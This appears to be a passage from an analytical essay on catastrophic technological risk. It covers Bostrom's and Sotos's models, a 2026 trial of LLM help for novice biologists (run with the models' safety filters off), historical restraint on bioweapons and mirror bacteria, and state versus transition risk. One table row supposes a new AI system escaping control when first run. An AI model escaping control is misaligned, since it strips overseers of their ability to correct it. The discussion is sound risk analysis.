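If there are a million capable people and each has a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is about 63 per cent. The expected number of attempts is one, but some years would have several and others none. With ten million capable people, at least one attempt a year would be practically certain.

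The value of *p* is mostly guesswork. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. He finds similar motives today among criminal hackers, some of whom have disabled a city's vital services to extort money. He also concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a computer, so hacking is evidence that such motives exist, but not of how many people would act on them with a nuclear weapon.

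*N* can be hard to determine even for weapons that already exist. Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner whom Bostrom cites, claimed that for at least part of the Cold War the United States had delegated the authority to launch nuclear weapons several ranks down the chain of command. Additional officers had the physical ability to launch them but not the authority. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three briefcases used to authorize a Soviet nuclear launch.

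Most attempts may fail. Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear weapons, but as far as anyone knows, no group outside government has ever had one. If a fraction *s* of attempts succeed, *p* × *s* replaces *p* in the formula. The table uses illustrative values of one in a million per person per year for *p* and one in 100 for *s*.

| Capable people | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | Chance of at least one success in a year | Chance of at least one success in a century |
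|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% | 63% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |

A high failure rate therefore delays disaster but does not remove the danger. With a million capable people, it turns a disaster expected within a year or two into one that is more likely than not within a century. The fraction of attempts that succeed also depends on the balance between attack and defence, which could change greatly over that time.

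The formula gives each capable person the same independent chance of attacking every year. Suppose instead that one person in a million is permanently disposed to attack and everyone else never would. A million capable people then have the same 63 per cent chance of including at least one attacker, but each year without an attempt is evidence that they do not, so the risk falls until new people acquire the skill. Attempts might also come in waves. If *p* is two in a million in turbulent years and zero in calm ones, and the two are equally common, the average is unchanged but the chance of an attempt in a randomly chosen year drops from 63 to 43 per cent. Neither possibility would make a world with ten million capable people safe, but both matter when the expected number of attempts is near one.

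Having more people with access can increase the risk even if none of them belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom and two co-authors use the term *unilateralist's curse* for cases in which many people share a goal but judge the evidence differently, and each can act alone. An example would be a well-meaning physicist who published the secret of easy nukes in the mistaken belief that openness was safer.

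### Sotos and the lifetime of civilizations

John Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, turns this reasoning into a model of how long a civilization lasts. He worries that biotechnology could give thousands or millions of people a power that until now only a handful have had. The model has two parameters. *E* is the number of people or groups able to end civilization, and *P* is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. The chance of surviving *t* years is:

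$$S(t) = (1-P)^{Et} \approx e^{-EPt}$$

This is the survival formula with a constant hazard rate of *E* × *P*. The chance of survival falls to one half after about 0.69/(*EP*) years, which is the median lifetime. With 1,000 capable actors, each with a yearly probability of one in a million, the median lifetime is about 690 years. With 10,000 actors it is 69 years, and with a million it is about eight months.

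Sotos estimated *E* by counting authors in PubMed, an index of biomedical research papers. He concludes that human civilization has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even under optimistic assumptions about how peaceful people are.

His estimate is lower because he assumes that the actors are independent and that the first attempt always succeeds. If only one attempt in 100 worked, the same inputs would give a median of thousands to tens of thousands of years. The author counts are also a doubtful measure of *E*, since someone can publish a competent genetics paper without knowing how to end civilization or having the equipment to do it. The result is best read as a condition for civilization to last: if *E* grows into the millions, *P* or the success rate must become extremely small and stay that way.

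Sotos also applies the model to civilizations on other planets. The share that survives halves with each median lifetime, so after 80 median lifetimes only about one civilization in 10²⁴ would be left. He offers this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. If every civilization develops advanced biotechnology before it spreads between the stars, hardly any would last long enough to be noticed.

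The silence is evidence for short lifetimes only if civilizations arise often. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) makes optimistic assumptions about how readily intelligent life appears. It estimates that if no more than one civilization is expected in the galaxy at a time, civilizations typically last at most about 5,000 years. If intelligent life arose a thousand times less often, the same reasoning would allow about five million years. Since nobody knows how often it arises, the silence is weak evidence about lifetimes and weaker still about biotechnology. In a 1978 passage that Nielsen quotes, Sagan called it premature to despair over the absence of visitors.

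### Why fewer dangerous people might help so little

In Sotos's model, halving the number of people who would end civilization halves the hazard rate and doubles the expected lifetime. Bostrom, who calls such people the "apocalyptic residual", estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent.

Bostrom points out that nobody knows how destructive the next weapon will be. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks it may be roughly as likely to let that person kill one million, ten million, 100 million, a billion or everyone. Civilizational devastation means about 1.2 billion deaths, which would take 1,200 attackers in the mildest case and 120, 12, two and one in the others. If 200 attackers remained active, they would be enough in four of the five cases. Cutting their number to 100 would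 prevent devastation in one of those four, but cutting it further to 50 or 25 would not prevent it in any of the others. Most halvings have no effect because they fall between two thresholds.

A smooth version of this argument gives Bostrom's figures. Let *K* be the number of attackers needed for devastation, and suppose that it is equally likely to fall in any of *D* successive powers of ten. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior. If there are *n* attackers, devastation follows whenever *K* is no larger than *n*. Halving their number helps only if *K* lies between *n*/2 and *n*, and the probability of that is:

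$$\frac{\log_{10} n-\log_{10}(n/2)}{D}=\frac{\log_{10} 2}{D}\approx\frac{0.301}{D}$$

Halving the residual lowers the risk by about 10 percentage points when the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, and by about 5 points when it covers six.

These are percentage points, which equal a 10 or 5 per cent cut in the risk only if devastation was already nearly certain. If *K* could be anything from one to a million and there are 1,000 attackers, the initial risk is 50 per cent, and halving the number of attackers lowers it to 45 per cent. This cuts the original risk by a tenth, twice the 5 per cent the formula seems to give. Bostrom's lower figures fit his definition of a Type-1 vulnerability, under which devastation is already extremely likely.

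Bostrom and Sotos differ mostly because Sotos asks how soon disaster comes, while Bostrom asks whether it comes at all. Suppose an effective defence will arrive in ten years. If the hazard rate until then is 5 per cent a year, halving it cuts the total risk from 39 to 22 per cent. If the rate is 200 per cent a year, or two expected devastating attacks annually, civilization almost certainly falls either way. Reducing the number of dangerous people therefore lowers the risk substantially at intermediate hazard rates, but the log-uniform prior gives those rates only a small share of the probability.

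The prior is a judgement, and someone with good reason to think that a particular weapon would need about as many attackers as there are should expect reducing their number to help much more. Bostrom allows two further exceptions. A new technique may at first need rare skills and equipment, so screening the staff of a few laboratories could make a real difference for several years. A general increase in benevolence might also help indirectly by making people more willing to cooperate on stronger safeguards.

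### Whether the skills are spreading

The models above depend heavily on how many people can do dangerous work, and there is now some experimental evidence on whether AI is increasing that number. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet. The other could also use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The only instruction they received was safety training and a short course on using AI. The people who assessed their results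 did not know which group they belonged to.

The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), which is no detectable difference. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

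After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The help probably gave a modest benefit, though the data are also consistent with no benefit.

The null result on the main measure is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates that occurred, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Those rates were also lower than the 12 and 27 per cent that specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted. People who know that AI systems score well on written biology tests seem to have underestimated how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. The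 models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and novices would have had trouble noticing the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The internet group's result is less comforting, because about one novice in 15 completed the core tasks in eight weeks with no teacher and no AI. But the researchers had supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into one continuous process. Participants who finished had learned several real skills but were still far from counting toward Sotos's *E*.

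If AI did multiply the number of capable people by 1.4, the median lifetime in Sotos's model would fall by about 30 per cent. That change is small compared with the uncertainty in his other inputs, but the estimate is for 2025. Participants received the trial's newest model four days before the trial ended, and developers have since released several more capable generations. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case, because tools built for biology were already reducing the kinds of error that held participants back, and people are getting better at using AI.

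### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen asks whether people, given enough scientific understanding, will find *recipes for ruin*, meaning instructions that are simple, easy to carry out, immensely destructive and almost impossible to govern. He calls the optimistic answer the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. He treats the friendly and vulnerable worlds as two ends of a continuum, and complains that many technology enthusiasts assume the friendly end without arguing for it.

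Nielsen worries because people are bad at guessing what nature allows. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, even though he had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well. There is also no general principle that makes destruction expensive. Nielsen calculates that the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of high explosive would cost about $50,000 as electricity. Nuclear weapons are scarce because of the materials they require rather than the energy.

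These examples are good reasons not to be confident in the Friendly World Hypothesis, though they don't help much in estimating how many recipes there are. Cases in which experts missed a danger are easy to find, but a fair count would also include dangers they expected that never arrived, such as the climate warfare that von Neumann thought was a few decades away. Nielsen observes that people's views depend heavily on their training. Physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce fire, superfluids and chain reactions, so they expect more surprises than economists do. The results of an expert poll would therefore depend partly on which fields the experts came from.

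A more basic objection is that nobody can test a hypothesis about every technology people might invent. Nielsen largely agrees. Someone could disprove the Friendly World Hypothesis by inventing a cheap device that killed everyone, but that would not show that the disaster was nearly inevitable, and nobody would survive to learn from it. But he argues that knowledge can still make a claim more or less plausible. Fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons were all hard to foresee from first principles, and each should make people somewhat less sure that nothing worse is possible. He also thinks the question is worth asking even without an answer, because people's assumptions about it already shape how they want to govern science.

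The objection succeeds against anyone who treats the hypothesis as established, and it applies equally to the friendly alternative. But researchers can separately study many of the factors that make a Type-1 vulnerability likely. They can measure how many novices complete a procedure, count how often groups have sought weapons of mass destruction, and forecast how many people will have a given skill by a given date. A claim that 100,000 people will be able to make a particular weapon by 2040 could be proved wrong. Such claims are a much better basis for burdensome policies than the mere possibility that the urn contains a black ball.

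The most direct test would be to look for a recipe, but Nielsen argues that scientists should resist doing so. He admits that he is drawn to the search himself, because proving that a recipe exists would be a fascinating puzzle. Anyone who found one would have good reason to keep quiet, and Bostrom points out that a fully successful effort to suppress a discovery might leave no public trace. The lack of a published recipe is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if researchers announced whatever they found.

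## Which risks are inevitable and which depend on choices

People who call technological disaster inevitable may mean that someone is bound to invent a particular technology, that its invention will lead to catastrophe, or that some catastrophe must come eventually because the hazard rate never falls towards zero. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and each leaves different choices open.

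Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90 per cent chance that someone invents a certain weapon this century, and a 20 per cent chance that it then devastates civilization. The overall chance of disaster is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 per cent. If the invention were certain, the chance would rise only to 20 per cent. But if safeguards halved the danger after invention, it would be 10 per cent even if the invention were certain. Nuclear weapons may be a similar case. After the discovery of fission in 1938, somebody was probably going to build a bomb, but no government has used one in war since 1945.

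### Catastrophe as a matter of time

By the survival formula, catastrophe must come eventually if the hazard rate stays above some fixed level. If the rate falls, the result depends on how fast. All three rates in this table start at 0.1 per cent a year, and *t* is the number of years from now:

| Hazard rate | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
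| Constant | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.1/(100 + *t*) | 79% | 63% | 50% | 0 |
| 10/(100 + *t*)² | 91% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

If the rate is 0.1/(100 + *t*), it halves in the first century and keeps falling towards zero, but so slowly that the cumulative risk grows without limit. Catastrophe is then inevitable in the strict sense, yet humanity has an even chance of lasting 100,000 years, about twenty times as long as recorded history. With the faster decline, humanity will probably never suffer the catastrophe.

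So "inevitable eventually" says very little about how soon. It also depends on an assumption about the future hazard rate, which people can influence.

### Whether people will invent everything possible

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) states the claim about invention in its most general form, the *technological completion conjecture*. According to this conjecture, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that a neglected capability gets easier to reach as knowledge and instruments improve elsewhere, until even a tiny effort is enough.

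The conjecture's condition would not hold if a catastrophe ended research or if research were permanently banned worldwide. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flight, and not particular machines, so blocking one route to a capability doesn't refute it. Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve however long people worked on it, or people might never develop something they could have developed.

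Even if the conjecture is true, it does not establish when capabilities will be obtained or in what order. It covers protective capabilities as well as destructive ones, so if it implies that people will become able to make every possible pathogen, it implies the same for every possible vaccine. Bostrom adds that people who obtain a capability may never use it.

The best evidence for the conjecture is that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples, including calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed separately. In early 1939, Szilard in New York and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris each found that splitting uranium releases spare neutrons, which a chain reaction needs. Szilard had asked Joliot not to publish, but Joliot's group published in March. Without either team, the world would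 probably have learned this within weeks.

Such lists can include only discoveries that somebody made, so they leave out those that everyone missed. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, two or more people will reach for the same apple in about 264 cases, and nobody will touch about 368 of the apples. Simultaneous discovery can therefore be common even when a generation misses more than a third of what it could have found.

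The comparison supports the conjecture more strongly over longer periods. If five generations each made 1,000 random attempts, together they would miss only about seven apples. This assumes that every apple is equally easy to reach. A capability that requires a large, expensive project with little reward along the way could remain undeveloped for much longer.

### How competition limits choice

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that military and economic competition may leave societies less choice about technology than their members think. In his account, a society that rejects a technology that makes its rivals richer or stronger will eventually have to adopt it or lose ground to them. He calls this mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Many scholars of technology emphasize how engineers, users and politics shape what people build. Dafoe argues that they can be right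 about a single society over a few years, while something closer to determinism is true of many societies over a long time.

Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan let gunmaking dwindle for some two centuries, during a long internal peace with little foreign contact. Historians disagree about how deliberate this restraint was. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan rearmed within a few decades.

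In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad similarly argue that states in general adopt new technology to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion, and that leaders do more to speed adoption when states compete harder.

They also observe that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad. This makes restraint look more feasible for inventions that don't exist yet, because a few countries at the frontier could delay them for everyone. Competition also pushes states only towards technologies that give them an advantage, so it gives them much less reason to build a pathogen that would kill their own population than to build better missiles.

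### The unilateralist's curse

Besides competition, the unilateralist's curse can also cause restraint to fail, even among people who share a goal. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the curse in 2016.

Suppose that publishing a certain discovery would do more harm than good. Several laboratories could publish it, and each judges independently, with a 16 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be beneficial. The chance of publication is 16 per cent with one laboratory, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty. The risk rises even though no laboratory is more reckless, because the outcome depends on the one that most overestimates the benefits, and a larger group is likely to contain a larger mistake. If the twenty laboratories decided by majority vote instead, the chance of publication would be less than one in 10,000.

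Bostrom mentions a similar real case from the late 1970s, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, the article's author, believed that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment avoid being questioned. Many other people knew the same secrets and kept quiet, but his article made them public anyway. It did no obvious harm, mainly because building a hydrogen bomb still takes the resources of a state.

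Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a *principle of conformity*, which asks people who could act alone to give weight to the judgement of others who could have acted and didn't. This is sensible when the others have considered the same question, but it works badly when the lone dissenter knows something they do not. The calculation exaggerates the problem somewhat, because scientists read the same papers and talk to each other, so twenty laboratories don't make twenty independent judgements. Even so, holding back is much easier while only a few people are able to act.

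### The case for giving up some technologies

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, and because small groups might be able to use them without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He called for *relinquishment*, by which he meant that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous while they still could, and limit the search for some kinds of knowledge. He hoped for a verification system and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction.

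Bostrom rejects general relinquishment, which would mean stopping all technological development. It would require people almost everywhere in the world to stop inventing, which he thinks is unrealistic. He also thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. A halt might not make people safe either, because they would still face the existing hazard rate.

He does support narrow limits, for example on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. Any enrichment method that uses less energy or a smaller plant would make it easier to produce bomb material secretly, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly be worth that. He thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder. Joy's proposal falls between narrow limits and a general halt. He didn't ask for an end to all research, but the fields that worried him include much of modern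 biology and computing, so giving them up would bring losses much closer to those of a general halt.

Narrow limits are useful only if people can keep to them. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, lists technologies that people have slowed or left alone, including human cloning, genetic modification of human embryos, geoengineering, nuclear power, and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. She finds embryo modification particularly striking because countries have barely pursued it, even though it might have made them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement to avoid it. One scientist in China did edit embryos, and the babies were born in 2018. A Chinese court sent him to prison.

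The list also includes restraint that was probably a mistake. According to Grace, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

Her examples refute the claim that people always pursue a technology as soon as it looks profitable, but not the completion conjecture, because a few decades of restraint are compatible with eventual development. She was looking for cases of restraint, so her list can't establish how often it succeeds. The details of individual cases are more informative about when restraint succeeds.

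### Three attempts at restraint

In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States closed its programme. He had strategic reasons as well as moral ones. Biological weapons were unpredictable on the battlefield, American nuclear weapons already deterred attack, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly have helped weaker countries. An international convention banning biological weapons opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975.

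The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the government blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

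The convention had no inspection system, and biological weapons work is easy to disguise as vaccine research. Some Soviet officials also seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. This is a serious problem for Joy, who used the American renunciation as a precedent. A country can give up a weapon and keep its word, as the United States apparently did, without getting its main rival to do the same. But the Soviet programme never led to a pandemic or a biological war, so even a large secret weapons programme did not make catastrophe inevitable.

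Efforts to control recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, went much better. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The following February, researchers met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later, as the work turned out safer than people had feared.

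That moratorium required little sacrifice, because it covered only a few types of experiment and lasted about seven months, delaying discoveries without preventing them. The few laboratories able to do the work also depended heavily on public funding.

Research on bird flu in 2011 was a harder case, because the scientists already had their results. Two teams had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. American advisers asked journals to leave out some details, and flu researchers voluntarily paused similar work for about a year. Journals eventually published both papers. Bostrom thinks the attempt at self-censorship may have backfired, because the public argument drew more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have. The pause still had a lasting effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* recounts that new American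 policies on such research followed it.

These cases suggest that restraint is easiest before anyone has the result, when few groups can do the work and it offers little military advantage.

### Mirror bacteria

Scientists who want to prevent the creation of mirror bacteria have most of these advantages. Many of life's molecules could exist in either of two forms, like left and right hands, but living things almost always use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to stop it, most antibiotics would probably do little against it, and the viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria might not affect it. If it escaped, it could infect people, animals and crops.

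According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), scientists first warned against mirror-life organisms in 1992. Public funders in the European Union, the United States and China still supported mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

The main warning came on 12 December 2024, when 38 scientists published an appeal in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»* counts two Nobel laureates among them. Several of the scientists had previously seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal and changed their minds while analysing the risks, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times opinion piece by co-hosts of a September 2026 conference on the subject in Singapore. The scientists said nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They asked funders not to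 support attempts, but they did not want to stop research on mirror-image molecules, some of which are useful as drugs.

The appeal carried a risk, because publishing 299 pages on a danger alerts careless or malicious people to it, as the argument over bird flu did. But the scientists had a better reason to publish than Szilard would have had in the easy nukes story, because they thought the capability was at least a decade away and would require large investments. A warning could reach funders and regulators long before anyone could misuse it.

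In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service reported that some researchers thought it imprudent to raise alarms about mirror life and call for moratoriums before anyone had shown that it was feasible or documented a threat. British scientific advisers have said the danger itself is uncertain, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from kz24.news. A mirror structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

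Researchers cannot safely document the threat, which weakens the objection that it is undocumented. The Singapore organizers concede that some of the most serious predictions are extrapolations that nobody can confirm without making the organism. The objection about timing is more reasonable, since early rules may restrict the wrong work. But waiting for proof of feasibility would mean waiting until somebody was close to success, when restraint would be much harder. A complete mirror organism also appears to offer little benefit beyond the scientific achievement, so little would be lost if a ban on making one proved mistaken.

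Official bodies have mostly sided with the scientists. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to develop rules. It warned that continued progress could make the work cheaper and simpler and allow a wider range of people to attempt it. The unilateralist's curse gets worse as more people are able to act. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and joined calls for a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

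On 20 July 2026 the White House science office approved a policy that replaced rules from 2024, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. The policy states that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks and that nobody should do it anywhere, in any circumstance (United States Government, 2026). It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson notes that a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms.

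Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Agencies have up to 120 days to issue guidance, so some details may remain unsettled until November 2026. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will confuse people about which studies the government will support.

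Vague wording matters here because scientists disagree about how early on the path to a mirror bacterium to draw the line. Mirror molecules last longer in the body because its enzymes cannot easily break them down, and more than 20 approved medicines contain at least one amino acid in the mirror-image form. Biologists trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch are also developing methods that could one day help build a mirror one. This is von Neumann's problem of helpful and harmful techniques that are too closely related to separate. The Singapore organizers suggest increasing scrutiny as research approaches a self-replicating organism, rather than relying on a single line. That seems right, although somebody still has to decide which experiments bring research closer to such an organism.

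As of October 2026, the world has no binding prohibition on creating mirror life, and many of the new restrictions do not cover privately funded work. But as far as anyone knows, no research group is trying to create it, and estimates that Ireland cites put it 10 to 30 years away even if someone were. The restraint so far is real but has required very little sacrifice, because nobody has had to give up an organism they could already make. Restraint will be harder to maintain if the work becomes cheap enough for a single laboratory to afford.

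### "Someone else will do it"

Even when a dangerous discovery is inevitable, a researcher usually has some effect on when it happens. Scientists may justify going ahead by arguing that someone else will make the discovery if they don't, but Bostrom says this confuses whether it happens with when. If a researcher had no effect on the date, their work would be a waste of time and money, and they should stop for that reason.

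Even a short delay can save many lives. Suppose that a new technology will create a 0.1 per cent chance of civilizational devastation each month until a defence arrives on a fixed date. Delaying the technology by one month removes one month of exposure. If devastation takes the form of mass death, it means at least 1.2 billion deaths, so the delay saves at least 1.2 million lives on average. Even if the monthly risk were a thousand times smaller, the delay would save at least 1,200.

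A handful of spies in the Manhattan Project sped up the Soviet atomic bomb, which was going to be built anyway. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded without the spies within another year or two.

The reply has some gaps. A scientist who publishes first gets the credit even if a rival would have published the next day, so the scientist may benefit from work that is a waste for society. That explains why people go ahead but hardly justifies it. More seriously, the calculation works only if the defence arrives on a fixed date. If people start work on a defence only after they have seen the threat, delaying the technology also delays the defence, and society is exposed for just as long.

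A better version of the excuse is that someone worse will develop the technology first. Holding back may then delay the technology by a month but leave it with a more careless or hostile owner, which could easily be worse. This argument depends on facts about the rival and can fail when those facts change. Many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they kept working after Germany's defeat.

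## Risk per year and risk per step: how speed changes the total

Delaying a dangerous weapon by a month saves lives if the defence against it will arrive on a fixed date, but not if the defence is also delayed by a month. Likewise, if all technology comes sooner, people face new dangers earlier but also reach any safer period after them earlier. Whether this makes survival more likely depends largely on whether the risk builds up with time or comes with each new technology.

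### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom made this distinction in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A *state risk* accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. He compares it to the risk that a sniper shoots a soldier, which grows the longer the soldier keeps his head above the parapet. A *step risk* comes with a particular change and disappears once the change is complete. It is more like the risk of crossing a minefield, which a person can't halve by running twice as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk *transition risk* in *The Precipice* (2020), as do Trammell and Aschenbrenner in their work.

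One way to tell them apart is to imagine that all invention stopped tomorrow. Asteroids would keep coming and missiles would stay in their silos, so both pose state risks. Nobody would run the next untried experiment, so its transition risk would vanish. Most dangerous technologies carry some of each:

| Source of danger | Transition risk | State risk |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | None | Present every year until people can prevent or survive the worst cases |
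| Nuclear weapons | The first test might have ignited the air | Somebody could use the arsenals in any year |
| Altered viruses | An experiment might start an outbreak | Stored samples can leak, and people can misuse published methods |
| Climate change | The move to an energy-hungry economy might set off extreme warming | Damage continues while temperatures stay high |
| Advanced AI | A new system might escape control when people first run it | Systems already in use can fail, or people can misuse them |

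Ord counts climate change as a transition risk because it comes with becoming a high-energy civilization. That is reasonable when looking over several centuries. For decisions this decade, the state risk matters too, because greenhouse gases would stay in the air even if the economy stopped changing.

Risks can easily be misclassified as state or step risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) lists synthetic biology, nanotechnology and autonomous weapons as step risks. This seems at best partly right for synthetic biology. The danger the paper describes is that the technology could let anyone cause an existential catastrophe, and that danger would last as long as people kept the ability. Sotos modelled it as a pure state risk, in which every capable person has some chance of attacking each year.

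Trammell and Aschenbrenner take Bostrom's urn as a picture of transition risk, since the danger seems to come from drawing the balls. This fits the Type-0 experiment that destroys the planet the first time anyone runs it. But in the easy nukes scenario, Szilard's discovery kills nobody. The deaths come later, in each year that people have both the knowledge and the materials.

### Moving faster through a dangerous period

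Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with state risk alone. In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A. "Technology" here means everything people can do, so a single level might include good vaccines and quick detection of new diseases as well as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens. A rises without limit, and the hazard rate can rise or fall as it does.

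Consider a small stretch of progress, dA. The time it takes to cross this stretch is its length divided by the speed of progress, dA/dt. The risk on the stretch is the hazard rate multiplied by that time. Adding up every stretch of technology must give the same total as adding up every year:

$$\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{dA/dt}\,dA$$

Speed appears only in the denominator of the right-hand side. A faster civilization passes through the same levels of technology and faces the same hazard rate at each, but for less time. If it always moves twice as fast, its cumulative risk is half as large.

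Suppose a civilization has a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year for 100 years and 0.4 per cent a year for the next 50, after which it is safe. Its cumulative risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so it has a 74 per cent chance of survival. If it went through both periods in half the time at the same yearly hazard rates, its cumulative risk would be 0.15 and its chance of survival 86 per cent.

Acceleration raises the risk at first, so people living through it might reasonably think it was a mistake. The faster civilization enters the dangerous period in year 50 instead of year 100, and by year 75 it has a 14 per cent chance of having perished, compared with 7 per cent for the slower one. Until about year 112, the slower civilization is more likely to have survived. In this model, then, someone who cares mainly about the next few generations has a reason to slow technology down, while someone who cares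 about survival in the very long run has a reason to speed it up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner draw the same contrast, which reverses the usual view that concern for the distant future favours caution. They credit Bostrom and Ord with making the basic point informally.

The result holds only if later technologies also come sooner. If one dangerous technology arrives early and the rest arrive when they would have anyway, people live with the danger for longer. The spies who sped up the Soviet atomic bomb may have done something like this, since they brought forward a weapon without bringing forward whatever might eventually make it safe.

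The effect of acceleration also depends on whether the cumulative risk is finite. If the hazard rate never falls below 0.1 per cent a year, catastrophe is certain in the end, and a temporary acceleration can change only when it happens. If new technology permanently raises the rate from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year, the expected time until catastrophe falls from 1,000 years to 100 once that technology arrives, so developing it earlier means humanity can expect to die out sooner.

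A permanent acceleration can sometimes make an infinite total hazard finite. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 divided by A, and A starts at 100. If A grows by one unit a year, the rate after *t* years is 0.1/(100 + *t*), which falls too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe. If A instead grows as (100 + *t*)²/100, the rate is 10/(100 + *t*)², and humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever. Progress would have to keep getting faster, because doubling its speed once would only halve the total, which would still be infinite.

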